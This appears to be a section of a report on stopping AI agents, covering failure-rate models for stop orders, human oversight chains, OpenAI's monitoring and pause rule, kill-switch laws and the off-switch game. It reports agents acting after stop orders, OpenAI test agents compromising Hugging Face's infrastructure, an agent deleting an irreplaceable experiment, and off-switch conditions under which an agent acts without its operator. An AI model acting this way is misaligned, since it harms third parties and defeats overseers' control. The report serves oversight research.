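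If there are failures, a team can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related runs, as Bouke recommends for runs that share a task. This does not work when there are no failures, because every resample also contains none, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. In that case, a cautious team would use the number of separate tickets in the formula rather than the number of runs.

### Four endings that compete

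A failure rate also depends on how long a run lasts and how else it can end. An agent that finishes quickly has fewer chances to do something wrong, however prone it is to do so. Bouke accounts for this with a competing-hazards model from survival analysis, where a patient may die of one disease before another develops.

The model divides a run into attempts, such as tool calls, up to a budget of K. At each attempt, a run that is still going can end in one of four ways:

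- It completes the task within its permissions, with probability s.
- The agent stops safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or handing it to a person, with probability g.
- An action takes effect outside the agent's permissions, with probability e.
- Something external terminates the run, with probability m. (Bouke writes this as d, which is the deadline here.)

Otherwise the run continues to the next attempt. The total chance of ending at an attempt is h = s + g + e + m. An out-of-scope action can come third, say, only if the run survived the first two attempts. The probability that a run ends with one within K attempts, called its cumulative incidence, is therefore:

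F(K) = e₁ + (1 − h₁)e₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)e₃ + … , up to attempt K

If the probabilities stay the same throughout, this simplifies to:

F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

If an agent has, at each attempt, a 10% chance of completing the task, a 5% chance of stopping safely, a 1% chance of acting out of scope and a 4% chance of being terminated externally, then h, the chance that the run ends at that attempt, is 0.20. The chance that it acts out of scope within ten attempts, F, is (0.01/0.20) × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 4.5%. Compounding the 1% risk over ten attempts would give 9.6%, more than twice as much, because it ignores the runs that end in some other way first. About 11% of runs are still going after the tenth attempt.

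Better stopping lowers the risk even if the agent is just as likely to act out of scope on each attempt. Doubling the chance of a safe stop to 10% lowers the risk to 3.8%. Allowing more attempts can only raise the risk. With the original figures, an operator who will accept a risk of at most 3% has to end runs after four attempts.

When a run uses up its budget of K attempts, the tester knows only that nothing had ended it by attempt K, so counting it as a failure or a stop is wrong. The usual solution is to divide the number of endings of each kind at each attempt by the number of runs still going. This works if the budget was fixed in advance, but not if testers stop watching whenever a run looks finished, because the runs they abandon differ from the ones they keep.

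Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, to see whether they recorded enough for this kind of analysis. None recorded everything it requires. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 58 did not record it at all. In addition, 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, which can misclassify successful runs. In DeployBench, 7 of the 16 GPT-5.3-Codex runs that ran out of time had succeeded.

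The counts depend on one auditor's reading, with a second check of a sample and a third pass over 50 evaluations. Deciding every unclear case the other way would raise the 26 to 38, or to 44 on the most generous reading. The 79 also includes evaluations that did not mention the difference. A more important limitation for operators is that the audit defines "safe stopping" as the agent's own decision to give up or ask for help, so an evaluation could be among the 26 even if no one sent the agent a stop order.

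### The model after a stop order

Bouke's model starts counting attempts when the run starts. This report's own adaptation, which has not been tested against data, starts counting at the stop order. In the adaptation, each attempt is one turn the AI model takes after the order, and the unwanted ending is a side effect that should not have happened.

Bouke splits e into two factors: a, the chance that the agent attempts the forbidden action, and b, the chance that the attempt takes effect. After a stop order, a depends mainly on the model's cooperation and b on the enforced controls. Message-only runs measure a, because turning off the enforced controls sets b to one. Runs with a script that always requests another action measure b, because the script sets a to one.

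Suppose that at each turn after the stop order, there is a 60% chance that the agent stops safely, a 30% chance that it requests another side effect, a 5% chance that it finishes without requesting one, and a 5% chance that a backup control cuts off its model output. With no gate on the tools, 30% of runs end in a late side effect. With a gate that lets through one forbidden request in ten, the formula gives 4.1% over ten turns. The rate is above 3%, a tenth of the original, because a blocked agent gets another turn and may use it to make another request.

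The gap grows when an agent keeps requesting side effects, so even a good gate protects much less. If the agent has an 80% chance of requesting another side effect at each turn and only a 10% chance of stopping, the same gate's failure rate appears to be 8% but reaches 27.5% over ten turns.

Assuming constant probabilities is crude, because a working gate will usually refuse an identical request every time. The model also ends at the first late side effect and leaves out restarts and unsafe final states, so it covers only part of stop effectiveness. To match the definition, the count should begin at the deadline and include only runs still active then.

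### Two stops, two rates

Cooperative and enforced stops need separate rates because they fail for different reasons. Pooling the 23% from Munirathinam's cooperative trials with the 100% from the enforced ones gives 62%, which describes neither control. A new model could change the cooperative rate without changing the enforcement code.

The separate failure rates of two controls do not determine how often both fail together. If the stop message fails 10% of the time and the enforced control fails 2% of the time, multiplying the rates gives a 0.2% chance that both fail, but this assumes the failures are independent. Without that assumption, Srivastava uses bounds due to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, which put the chance between zero and 2%. At 2%, the message fails every time the enforced control does, so it adds no protection.

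The two stop controls probably don't fail independently, because they often share a cause of failure. A slow tool call can delay the message and also keep running after the harness cancels it. Heavy load can also make both controls fail. Suppose that one stop attempt in ten happens under heavy load, when each control fails half the time, and that each fails only 2% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the controls fail independently of each other within each level of load. Each control then fails 6.8% of the time overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.46%, or about one in 220, but the true rate is 2.5%, or about one in 40.

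The same caution applies to upper limits. If each control passes 120 independent trials, the upper limit on each control's failure rate is 2.5%. Squaring that to claim a joint failure rate of 0.06% would require evidence that the controls fail independently, which neither set of trials provides. Srivastava asks for a test with both controls degraded at once before anyone treats them as independent.

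Even Fréchet's upper bound assumes that the combined stop works whenever at least one control does. But the two controls can interfere with each other, as in the earlier standby pump example. The report therefore needs to give the combined stop's own rate alongside the separate rates, with the combined rate measured under the conditions most likely to defeat both controls.

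## Who may order a stop, and can they do it in time?

Every stop trial begins with a stop order, so an agent can score 99% for stop effectiveness and still do serious damage because nobody gives the order. In ordinary use, somebody has to notice the trouble, and somebody with the authority to stop the agent has to decide to use it, while there is still harm left to prevent. Only then does it matter whether the order works. The chance of getting through all three stages is a product:

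P(harm halted in time) = P(noticed in time) × P(stop ordered in time, given that someone noticed) × P(order works, given that someone gave it in time)

Suppose people notice 70% of the maintenance agent's harmful mistakes in time, order a stop in 80% of the cases they notice, and 99% of those orders work. They would then stop about 55% of the mistakes (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.99). Out of 1,000 mistakes, people would fail to notice 300 in time, notice another 140 but not order a stop in time, and order a stop that fails in about six. A stop control that always worked would raise the share stopped by about half a percentage point, while noticing 80% of the mistakes instead of 70% would raise it by about eight points.

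Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the stage before, so multiplying them does not assume that the stages are independent. But this makes the last probability harder to measure. People may notice trouble mostly when many tickets go wrong at once, which is also when the stop control is under heavy load. A 99% success rate from trials at random moments would then be higher than the rate in the incidents where people use the control.

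All three stages must also fit within the same limited time. In the earlier drill, an e-mail to the supplier waited 60 seconds in the outbox. If the duty manager needs 45 seconds to spot the mistake and 20 to decide, even an instant stop would come after the e-mail has gone. A team can time all three stages by planting a harmless mistake in an ordinary shift, without warning the duty manager, and recording when she notices it, when she gives the order and when the last side effect commits.

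### What the person giving the order needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a person who supervises an AI system can actually reduce its risks. Drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, they argue that such a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
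- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Stop trials measure part of the first condition. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, and good trials would find that fault. Sterz and colleagues also exclude workplaces where everybody disregards the supervisor's actions by default, but trials are unlikely to reveal this because participants know that the order counts.

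To have epistemic access, a person must see what the agent is doing and know what an intervention will do. *The Law of Stop* describes a railway accident that followed a shutdown. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was standing on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. Firefighters put out a fire in the lead locomotive and shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. A duty manager who halts the maintenance agent without knowing that pump 3 is off faces the same problem on a much smaller scale.

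Self-control can fail through boredom as well as panic. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth condition can fail if a duty manager's bonus depends on the number of tickets closed, because she then has a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

On this account, the first three conditions are also enough to make the person morally responsible. So a company cannot make a duty manager responsible for the agent's queued e-mails just by writing it into her job description, because she has to be able to see and stop them. The argument is conceptual and sets no threshold for how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues present it as one possible account, based on the assumption that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk.

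### Who has the authority

Letting anyone stop a machine does not guarantee that someone will. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, describes a February 2026 accident in which a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although anyone may press it and an inspection would probably have found nothing wrong with it. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

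Usually only a few people can stop an AI agent, and they may work for different companies. According to Perez, the agent's program and the model usually run on servers that belong to different firms. A duty manager who can stop the program may therefore have to phone the company that hosts the model and ask it to cut off the model's output, and that company has to believe that she is entitled to ask.

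If everyone can stop the agent, some people will do it for no good reason. One compromise is to let anyone on the shift pause the agent, since a pause is fairly easy to undo, but let only the duty manager end or resume the work. The team then needs a named deputy for every hour the agent runs. If the only person with authority is asleep when the agent starts e-mailing tenants at three in the morning, the second probability in the chain is close to zero.

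### Noticing trouble and agreeing that it is trouble

People who supervise automated systems often stop checking the evidence and accept the system's output instead, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Sterz and colleagues review research in which people relied too heavily on automated systems and missed wrong or unfair results. They also cite the opposite error, in which people trusted a system too little and overrode correct results.

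The evidence is mixed, however, and operators in some of the reviewed studies did catch the system's mistakes. Training operators or showing them the system's confidence level has helped, but not consistently. Much of this research concerns people who check a system's outputs or decisions, which is a different job from watching an agent work through hundreds of steps. A supervisor watching an agent has more chances to notice a problem but also much more to read.

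Even people who read every step may disagree about when to intervene. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three trained annotators a 56-action record of one agent fixing a fault in astronomy software. For each action, the annotators marked whether the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or clarify something before going on. They all had the same written instructions to treat intervention as the exception.

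One annotator flagged eight actions, another flagged six and the third flagged 15. Of the 23 different actions they flagged, 17 were flagged by only one annotator and none by all three. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.047. The annotators agreed even less about what kind of intervention the agent needed. One of them chose "pause", the option closest to a stop order, four times, another chose it once and the other never chose it.

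This was a single run with three annotators, so the exact figure means little. The agent also fixed the fault in the end, and people would presumably agree more often about an agent deleting a customer's files. But the instructions were not easy to follow. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and Modgil discarded those answers and asked for a second attempt after a clearer briefing.

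Replacing the annotators with AI models did not produce consistent judgments about when to intervene. A small model never flagged an action for intervention. Two larger models, given the whole run up to each action, flagged between 7% and 32% of actions for each kind of intervention. When shown only the three previous thoughts, one of the larger models flagged six actions the first time and 13 when Modgil repeated the test with identical settings.

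Operators can rely less on such judgments by writing down some specific triggers in advance, such as "stop the agent if it tries to spend more than £500 on one ticket". A vague trigger such as "stop the agent if it looks confused" leaves room for the disagreement that Modgil found. Simple rules will miss unusual problems, so people will still have to use their judgment for those. A team can find out how much its duty managers' judgments differ by giving several of them the same old logs and asking each to mark where they would have stopped the agent.

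### Interrupting work that would have succeeded

An operator who intervenes at every sign of trouble will interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this can do. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict whether an agent would fail its task. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

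Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of questions that require several searches, interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best. GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points on the same questions. On simulated household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed, interventions raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate slightly, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

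Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

An intervention therefore raises the success rate only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In a pilot with the household tasks, interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so they would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, which gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points under the formula. If the same agent had failed only half the time, the same interventions would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

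These corrections came from an automatic critic, and the agent carried on afterwards. A stop that ends the work cannot rescue the task, so its only value is in the harm it prevents. The same kind of calculation still helps decide when to stop. If q is the chance that the run will cause harm, H is the loss from that harm and C is the loss from a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when q is greater than C ÷ (H + C).

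If a needless stop costs the building £20 in delay and a wrong order costs £380 to put right, the duty manager should stop the agent whenever the chance of a wrong order is above 5%. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 stops will be unnecessary. The policy is still correct, but it will feel wrong to the manager who keeps halting good work, and her colleagues may start to complain. A pause that preserves the ticket's state lowers the cost of a needless stop, so she can reasonably act on weaker suspicions. It also makes her mistakes less embarrassing, which may matter as much in practice.

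### The July 2026 incident and OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The people who notice a problem and those with authority to stop the agent can also work for different organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

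Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it had no authority over the agents and did not know whom to ask. OpenAI had the authority but had not yet connected the intrusion with its test. The speed of OpenAI's stop controls made little difference to a delay of that length, and the 35 seconds that its later Control Room needs would also have added little. An operator can shorten this kind of delay by making its agents identifiable to outsiders and giving outsiders a phone number that somebody answers. Neither measure helps if the agent conceals where its requests come from, so the operator also has to monitor the agent itself.

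In August, OpenAI described a new monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity.

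If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they "are expected to pause the activity". This rule addresses the kind of disagreement that Modgil found, because the activity should pause even if the teams still disagree about whether something is wrong.

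However, people still have to answer the page and carry out the pause, so the second probability in the chain stays below one. The two periods also add up to an hour. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make 720 calls in that time, and more while the stop control takes effect. For an agent that can move money, an operator would want either a much shorter limit or a pause that starts automatically with the alarm and ends when someone clears it.

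OpenAI requires this monitoring for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and whenever its Astra model uses tools. Its previous monitoring did not cover all of these. OpenAI estimates that the new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. In its post, the company does not report how many alarms have been false or how often the teams have paused anything, and operators would need both numbers to judge whether the rule works.

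### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for stops in a much larger set of cases, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop a coding scheme. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the remaining 1,400 without access to the other's answers. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

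| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology for a stop existed, but the legal or institutional authority did not | 506 |
| The technology for a stop did not yet exist | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. The 340 incidents in the second row are the most relevant to the chain, because somebody could have acted and did not. In some of these, people missed the problem, and in others they saw it and did nothing. When a system was stopped, an institution usually did it, such as a company that withdrew its product or a court or agency that issued an order. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from an automatic cut-off inside the system.

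In most of these incidents nobody gave a stop order, so the 80% does not measure how often stop orders fail. The database also contains mainly public failures, so it probably leaves out cases where an operator quietly halted an agent before it did any harm. Perez counts an incident as having no stop if the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is still among the 972.

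Some of the classifications are doubtful. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but four in five incidents fall into one category, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.46. The models agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in about 60% of incidents. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and he decided the cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake. He chose those incidents mostly because they were difficult, so that rate does not apply to the whole set.

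The number in the third row is large partly because Perez counted harms from deepfakes and other fabricated content as cases of missing legal authority. He concedes that another reader might count many of them as cases of missing technology, because nobody can yet screen such content reliably.

The main limitation for operators of AI agents is that few of the incidents involved agents. Only 120 concerned systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were self-driving cars or robots. Something stopped the system in 32% of these 120 incidents, compared with 18% of incidents with no such autonomy. In 35 of the 120, a stop was possible in principle but missing, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical. Six of those 30 involved software agents. This hints that stop controls may be a bigger problem for agents than for other AI, but six cases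 are too few to establish that.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping duties in seven. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stopping duty, and counting them as one entry would make the result seven out of 28. The list also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which let an agency suspend an automated system.

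A government without a dedicated power to stop an AI system may use another power that is poorly suited to the task. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The order worked, but it stopped far more use than the government had asked for, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. The restrictions ended in stages, and Anthropic released the public model worldwide again on 1 July.

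Three legal texts have attracted particular attention, and they differ in whether anyone has to show that the stop works.

| | What it asks for | Testing of the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure in high-risk systems | None specified in the provision | Enacted, with high-risk duties postponed |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A technical capability to stop or shut down the largest AI systems | None in advance; an audit after a government order | A bill before the House |
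| California's executive order | Advice on whether to require a kill switch | Advice on continuing independent verification | Signed; it imposes no kill switch |

The EU provision, as quoted in *The Law of Stop*, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must meet this requirement, and the customer assigns those people. Before the system goes on sale, the supplier must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs. The provision is better than most because it mentions a safe state, but it does not define one or set a deadline or success rate for stopping. No public authority can order anyone to stop the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August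 2028.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. Under a draft dated 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would have to confirm it had complied, and the government would then check by audit, inspection or other means.

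The draft does not require companies to test the capability before an emergency, and one clause may even discourage testing. Under that clause, a failure to comply that results from a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its shutdown could discover a fault on the day the government ordered it to act, and would apparently still have 30 days to repair the fault without a penalty. Requiring companies to run regular stop trials and report the results would close that gap.

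The bill was introduced on 23 July, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives. By 5 October it had gained cosponsors from both parties, according to the legislation-tracking site PolicyRisk, but there had been no roll-call vote.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his executive order on 18 September. State agencies had until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch is feasible, but the order does not require one, as The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) makes clear. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* adds that the agencies also had to consider whether state law should require ongoing independent checks that the switch is effective. Of the three texts, only this one raises the possibility of requiring someone outside the company to test the stop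 regularly.

Even if California adopts the idea, testing could not begin at once. A state law enacted in September creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, but the order gives the responsible agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving those organisations.

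## Why should higher task success not make up for weaker stop control?

None of these three legal texts sets a minimum success rate for stop orders, so operators have to decide for themselves how much stop control is enough. The decision is hardest when the agent that is more difficult to stop is also better at its job. Suppose the company that runs the office building can choose between two agents, both invented:

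| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 88% |
| Stop effectiveness | 99.5% | 97% |
| Equal-weight average | 89.75% | 92.5% |
| Failed stops per 1,000 stop orders | 5 | 30 |

B has a higher average than A, but it fails six times as many stop orders. This difference barely affects the average because both agents' stop effectiveness is close to 100%. Compared with A, B loses only 1.25 points on the average for its weaker stop control and gains four for its higher task success.

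The average also sets how many completed tickets make up for one failed stop, although nobody chose that number. Suppose the company gives its agent 100,000 tickets a year and orders a stop on 200 of them. One percentage point of task success is then 1,000 tickets, and one point of stop effectiveness is two stop orders. Weighting the points equally means accepting one more failed stop for every 500 more completed tickets. If the company ordered 5,000 stops a year, the same average would accept one more failed stop for every 20 more completed tickets. The company could use other weights, and A would win if stop effectiveness had more than about 76% of the weight. But the company would need to justify its choice by working out how much harm a failed stop does.

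### The argument and its premises

The argument against trading stop control for task success has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Task success is an average that mostly describes ordinary runs.
2. A stop order matters in the runs where the agent or its instructions are wrong.
3. The losses in those runs can be large, irreversible or unknown.
4. A working stop limits errors that the designers of the task score did not foresee.
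5. So a gain in task success cannot by itself offset a loss of stop control.

The first premise has good support. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a mean success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of how consistent, robust, predictable and safe the agents were. These measures improved much less than accuracy did over 24 months of model releases. The study shows that task success is a poor guide to reliability in general, but none of the twelve measures concerns stop orders, so it does not show how well task success predicts stop control.

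A task score can count a run as a success even when the agent caused serious damage. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs of agents on software, computer-use and science tasks. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the agent then finished its task, so the run counted as solved.

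B's higher task score should not count as extra evidence of stop control, because B's measured stop effectiveness of 97% already includes any benefit from being good at following instructions. There may be such a benefit for cooperative stops, since an agent that follows instructions well should also be good at following an instruction to stop. Task success can also rise for reasons unrelated to stopping. Rahman and colleagues raised an agent's success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, about the difference between A and B, by having a small model choose the best of several runs. The agent itself did not change, so there is no reason to think it would be any easier to stop.

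The second premise is mostly right. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%, so someone else often has to step in. But the premise is slightly too narrow, because operators also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong, for example when a tenant cancels a request.

When the instructions are wrong, higher task success can make the outcome worse. Suppose some tickets name the wrong pump, the duty manager orders a stop on every one of them in time, and an agent whose stop fails is as likely to finish a wrong job as a right one. A would finish 0.4% of the wrong jobs (0.80 × 0.005) and B about 2.6% (0.88 × 0.03). B would finish more than six times as many wrong jobs as A, and a small part of that difference comes from its higher task success.

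The third premise is only that losses *can* be large, and in many jobs they cannot be. This is the weakest point in the argument, and it is why accepting weaker stop control for higher task success is sometimes justified.

The fourth premise depends on how much evaluations miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the behaviour it had seen, and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict everything a model will do. A stop is valuable in such cases because the operator can use it before understanding the problem.

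However, stop trials are also a fixed evaluation, and the next unforeseen error may come with an unforeseen reason for the stop to fail. A's 99.5% and B's 97% could therefore both be too high for the cases that the fourth premise is about. This is a reason to trust both figures less, but not to let B's task success make up for the difference between them.

The words "by itself" matter in the conclusion because the premises show only that a task gain cannot justify weaker stop control until someone has estimated how much harm a failed stop would do. They do not rule out a gain large enough to justify it. Under a rule that strict, an agent with 10% task success and 99.6% stop effectiveness would rank above agent A, which hardly anyone would want.

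### When a trade is justified

With 100,000 tickets a year, B completes 8,000 more than A. With 200 stop orders, B fails six and A fails one. B is therefore the worse choice only if a failed stop costs more, on average, than 1,600 completed tickets (8,000 ÷ 5). In general:

break-even cost of a failed stop = (tasks × gain in task success) ÷ (stop orders × loss of stop effectiveness)

If a completed ticket is worth £5 to the company, the break-even cost is £8,000. Suppose the agent can only order parts, and the purchasing system caps its spending at £500 per ticket. A failed stop then costs at most a few hundred pounds, and the company should choose B. Li and colleagues, who argue that AI safety requires control, accept that flexibility and few interventions may be reasonable in low-risk settings. In high-risk settings, they argue, losing control may do more harm than occasional interruptions.

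The limit on losses has to hold even when the stop fails. A limit built into the purchasing system still holds, but an instruction to spend no more than £500 may not, because whatever made the agent miss the stop order could also make it miss the instruction. A limit per ticket is also not enough if the agent can open new tickets.

The result depends heavily on how often the company orders a stop. With 5,000 stop orders a year instead of 200, B fails 125 more of them than A does, and the break-even point falls from 1,600 tickets to 64. The same two agents could therefore rank differently in buildings with different numbers of stop orders.

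A more serious problem is that the calculation uses the average cost of a failed stop, which may depend almost entirely on rare cases. Suppose 99 out of 100 failed stops cost £100 each, and the other costs £2 million because the agent shuts off the cooling to a tenant's server room. The average is about £20,100, so A is clearly the better choice. But in about 94% of years, none of B's six failed stops would be the expensive kind. The company would lose £600 to failed stops and gain £40,000 from extra completed tickets, so B would seem to have been the right choice.

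Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would look good in an average. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint that must not worsen. Their separate safety score still has a milder form of the same problem, because it multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are. An agent with the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with the least severe kind in 4% of tasks.

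For some agents, the company may have no usable estimate of the harm a failed stop would do. If the agent can overwrite tenants' safety records, for example, the damage might come to light years later or not at all. The break-even figure is still 1,600 tickets, but the company has no estimate to compare it with, so the argument is strongest in these cases.

### Does a better agent need fewer stops?

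B makes fewer mistakes than A, so its operator may have fewer reasons to stop it. To match A's one failed stop a year, B would have to receive only about 33 stop orders instead of 200.

B's higher task success gives no reason to expect a fall that large in stop orders. B fails 12% of its tickets, two fifths less than A's 20%. If stop orders fell in proportion, B would receive 120 a year and fail 3.6 of them, still more than three times as many as A. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because some stop orders have nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. Tenants will cancel requests and tickets will name the wrong pump just as often with B.

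The objection does make B look better. With 2.6 extra failed stops instead of five, the break-even point rises from 1,600 tickets to about 3,100. A company that relies on this should check why stop orders fell, since people may also order fewer stops because they trust the agent and no longer watch it closely.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model in which we can calculate the exact value of being able to stop an agent. The model has one agent, one person and one possible action. The agent can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The agent's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain whether the action will do so.

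Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- Acting alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting, with an operator who always decides correctly and a stop that always works: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the operator's decision depends on whether the action is good, which the agent does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the operator is perfectly rational. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad, even if the agent is nearly certain that it is good.

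In the original game, switching the agent off always works if the agent has waited. If the stop works only with probability p, the harmful action sometimes goes ahead despite the operator's order, and the value of waiting becomes:

6 − 8(1 − p)

The 8 is the chance of harm multiplied by its size (0.4 × 20). The value is 5.96 with A's stop effectiveness and 5.76 with B's. It reaches zero when stop effectiveness is 25%, and below that the operator would do better not to use the agent.

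These figures are based on both agents having the same 60% chance of being right. If we instead use each agent's own task success rate, and every failed task would do 20 points of harm, A is worth 7.98 and B is worth 8.73, so the game does not prove that higher task success can never make up for weaker stop control. A is better only when a harmful action does more than about 308 points of harm, or 31 times what a good action gains. This threshold is far below the earlier 1,600 because every failed task in the game calls for a stop order, whereas the company ordered only one stop for every 500 tickets.

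The game has only one agent and one decision, the person knows exactly what the action is worth, and nothing is lost by waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend it to groups and find that agents that would each wait for a person when alone may not all do so together. The group still waits if the value of the combined actions is the sum of their separate values, but it may not if the actions interact. This is a theoretical finding about idealised agents, but it suggests that the company should not assume A's 99.5% holds for a team of agents if it tested only one.

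### Operators who are wrong or malicious

An operator can also stop an agent that was doing the right thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because a small child cannot tell whether the car is driving badly.

The better the agent is, the more accurate the operator has to be for asking to be worthwhile. Suppose the action in the game is good with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, so that acting without asking is worth 7. Asking an operator who always decides correctly is worth 9. If the operator decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 9 − 11e, which is less than 7 once e exceeds about 18%.

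Real people are more likely to be wrong when little is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula that reflects this. The operator approves an action worth u with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable operator. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues show that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives only when:

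|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

For example, suppose the agent expects the action to be worth 5, with a standard deviation of 10. If β is 5, the operator would wrongly approve an action worth −10 about 12% of the time. The limit is then 10, which is above the expected value of 5, so the agent should wait. If β is 25, the operator would approve that action about 40% of the time. The limit falls to 2, and the agent does better by acting alone. The exact limit may not hold in practice, because *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both the normal distribution and this model of human error typically unrealistic. The paper gives a more general solution, in which the agent's choice depends on five statistics of its beliefs and of the person's irrationality.

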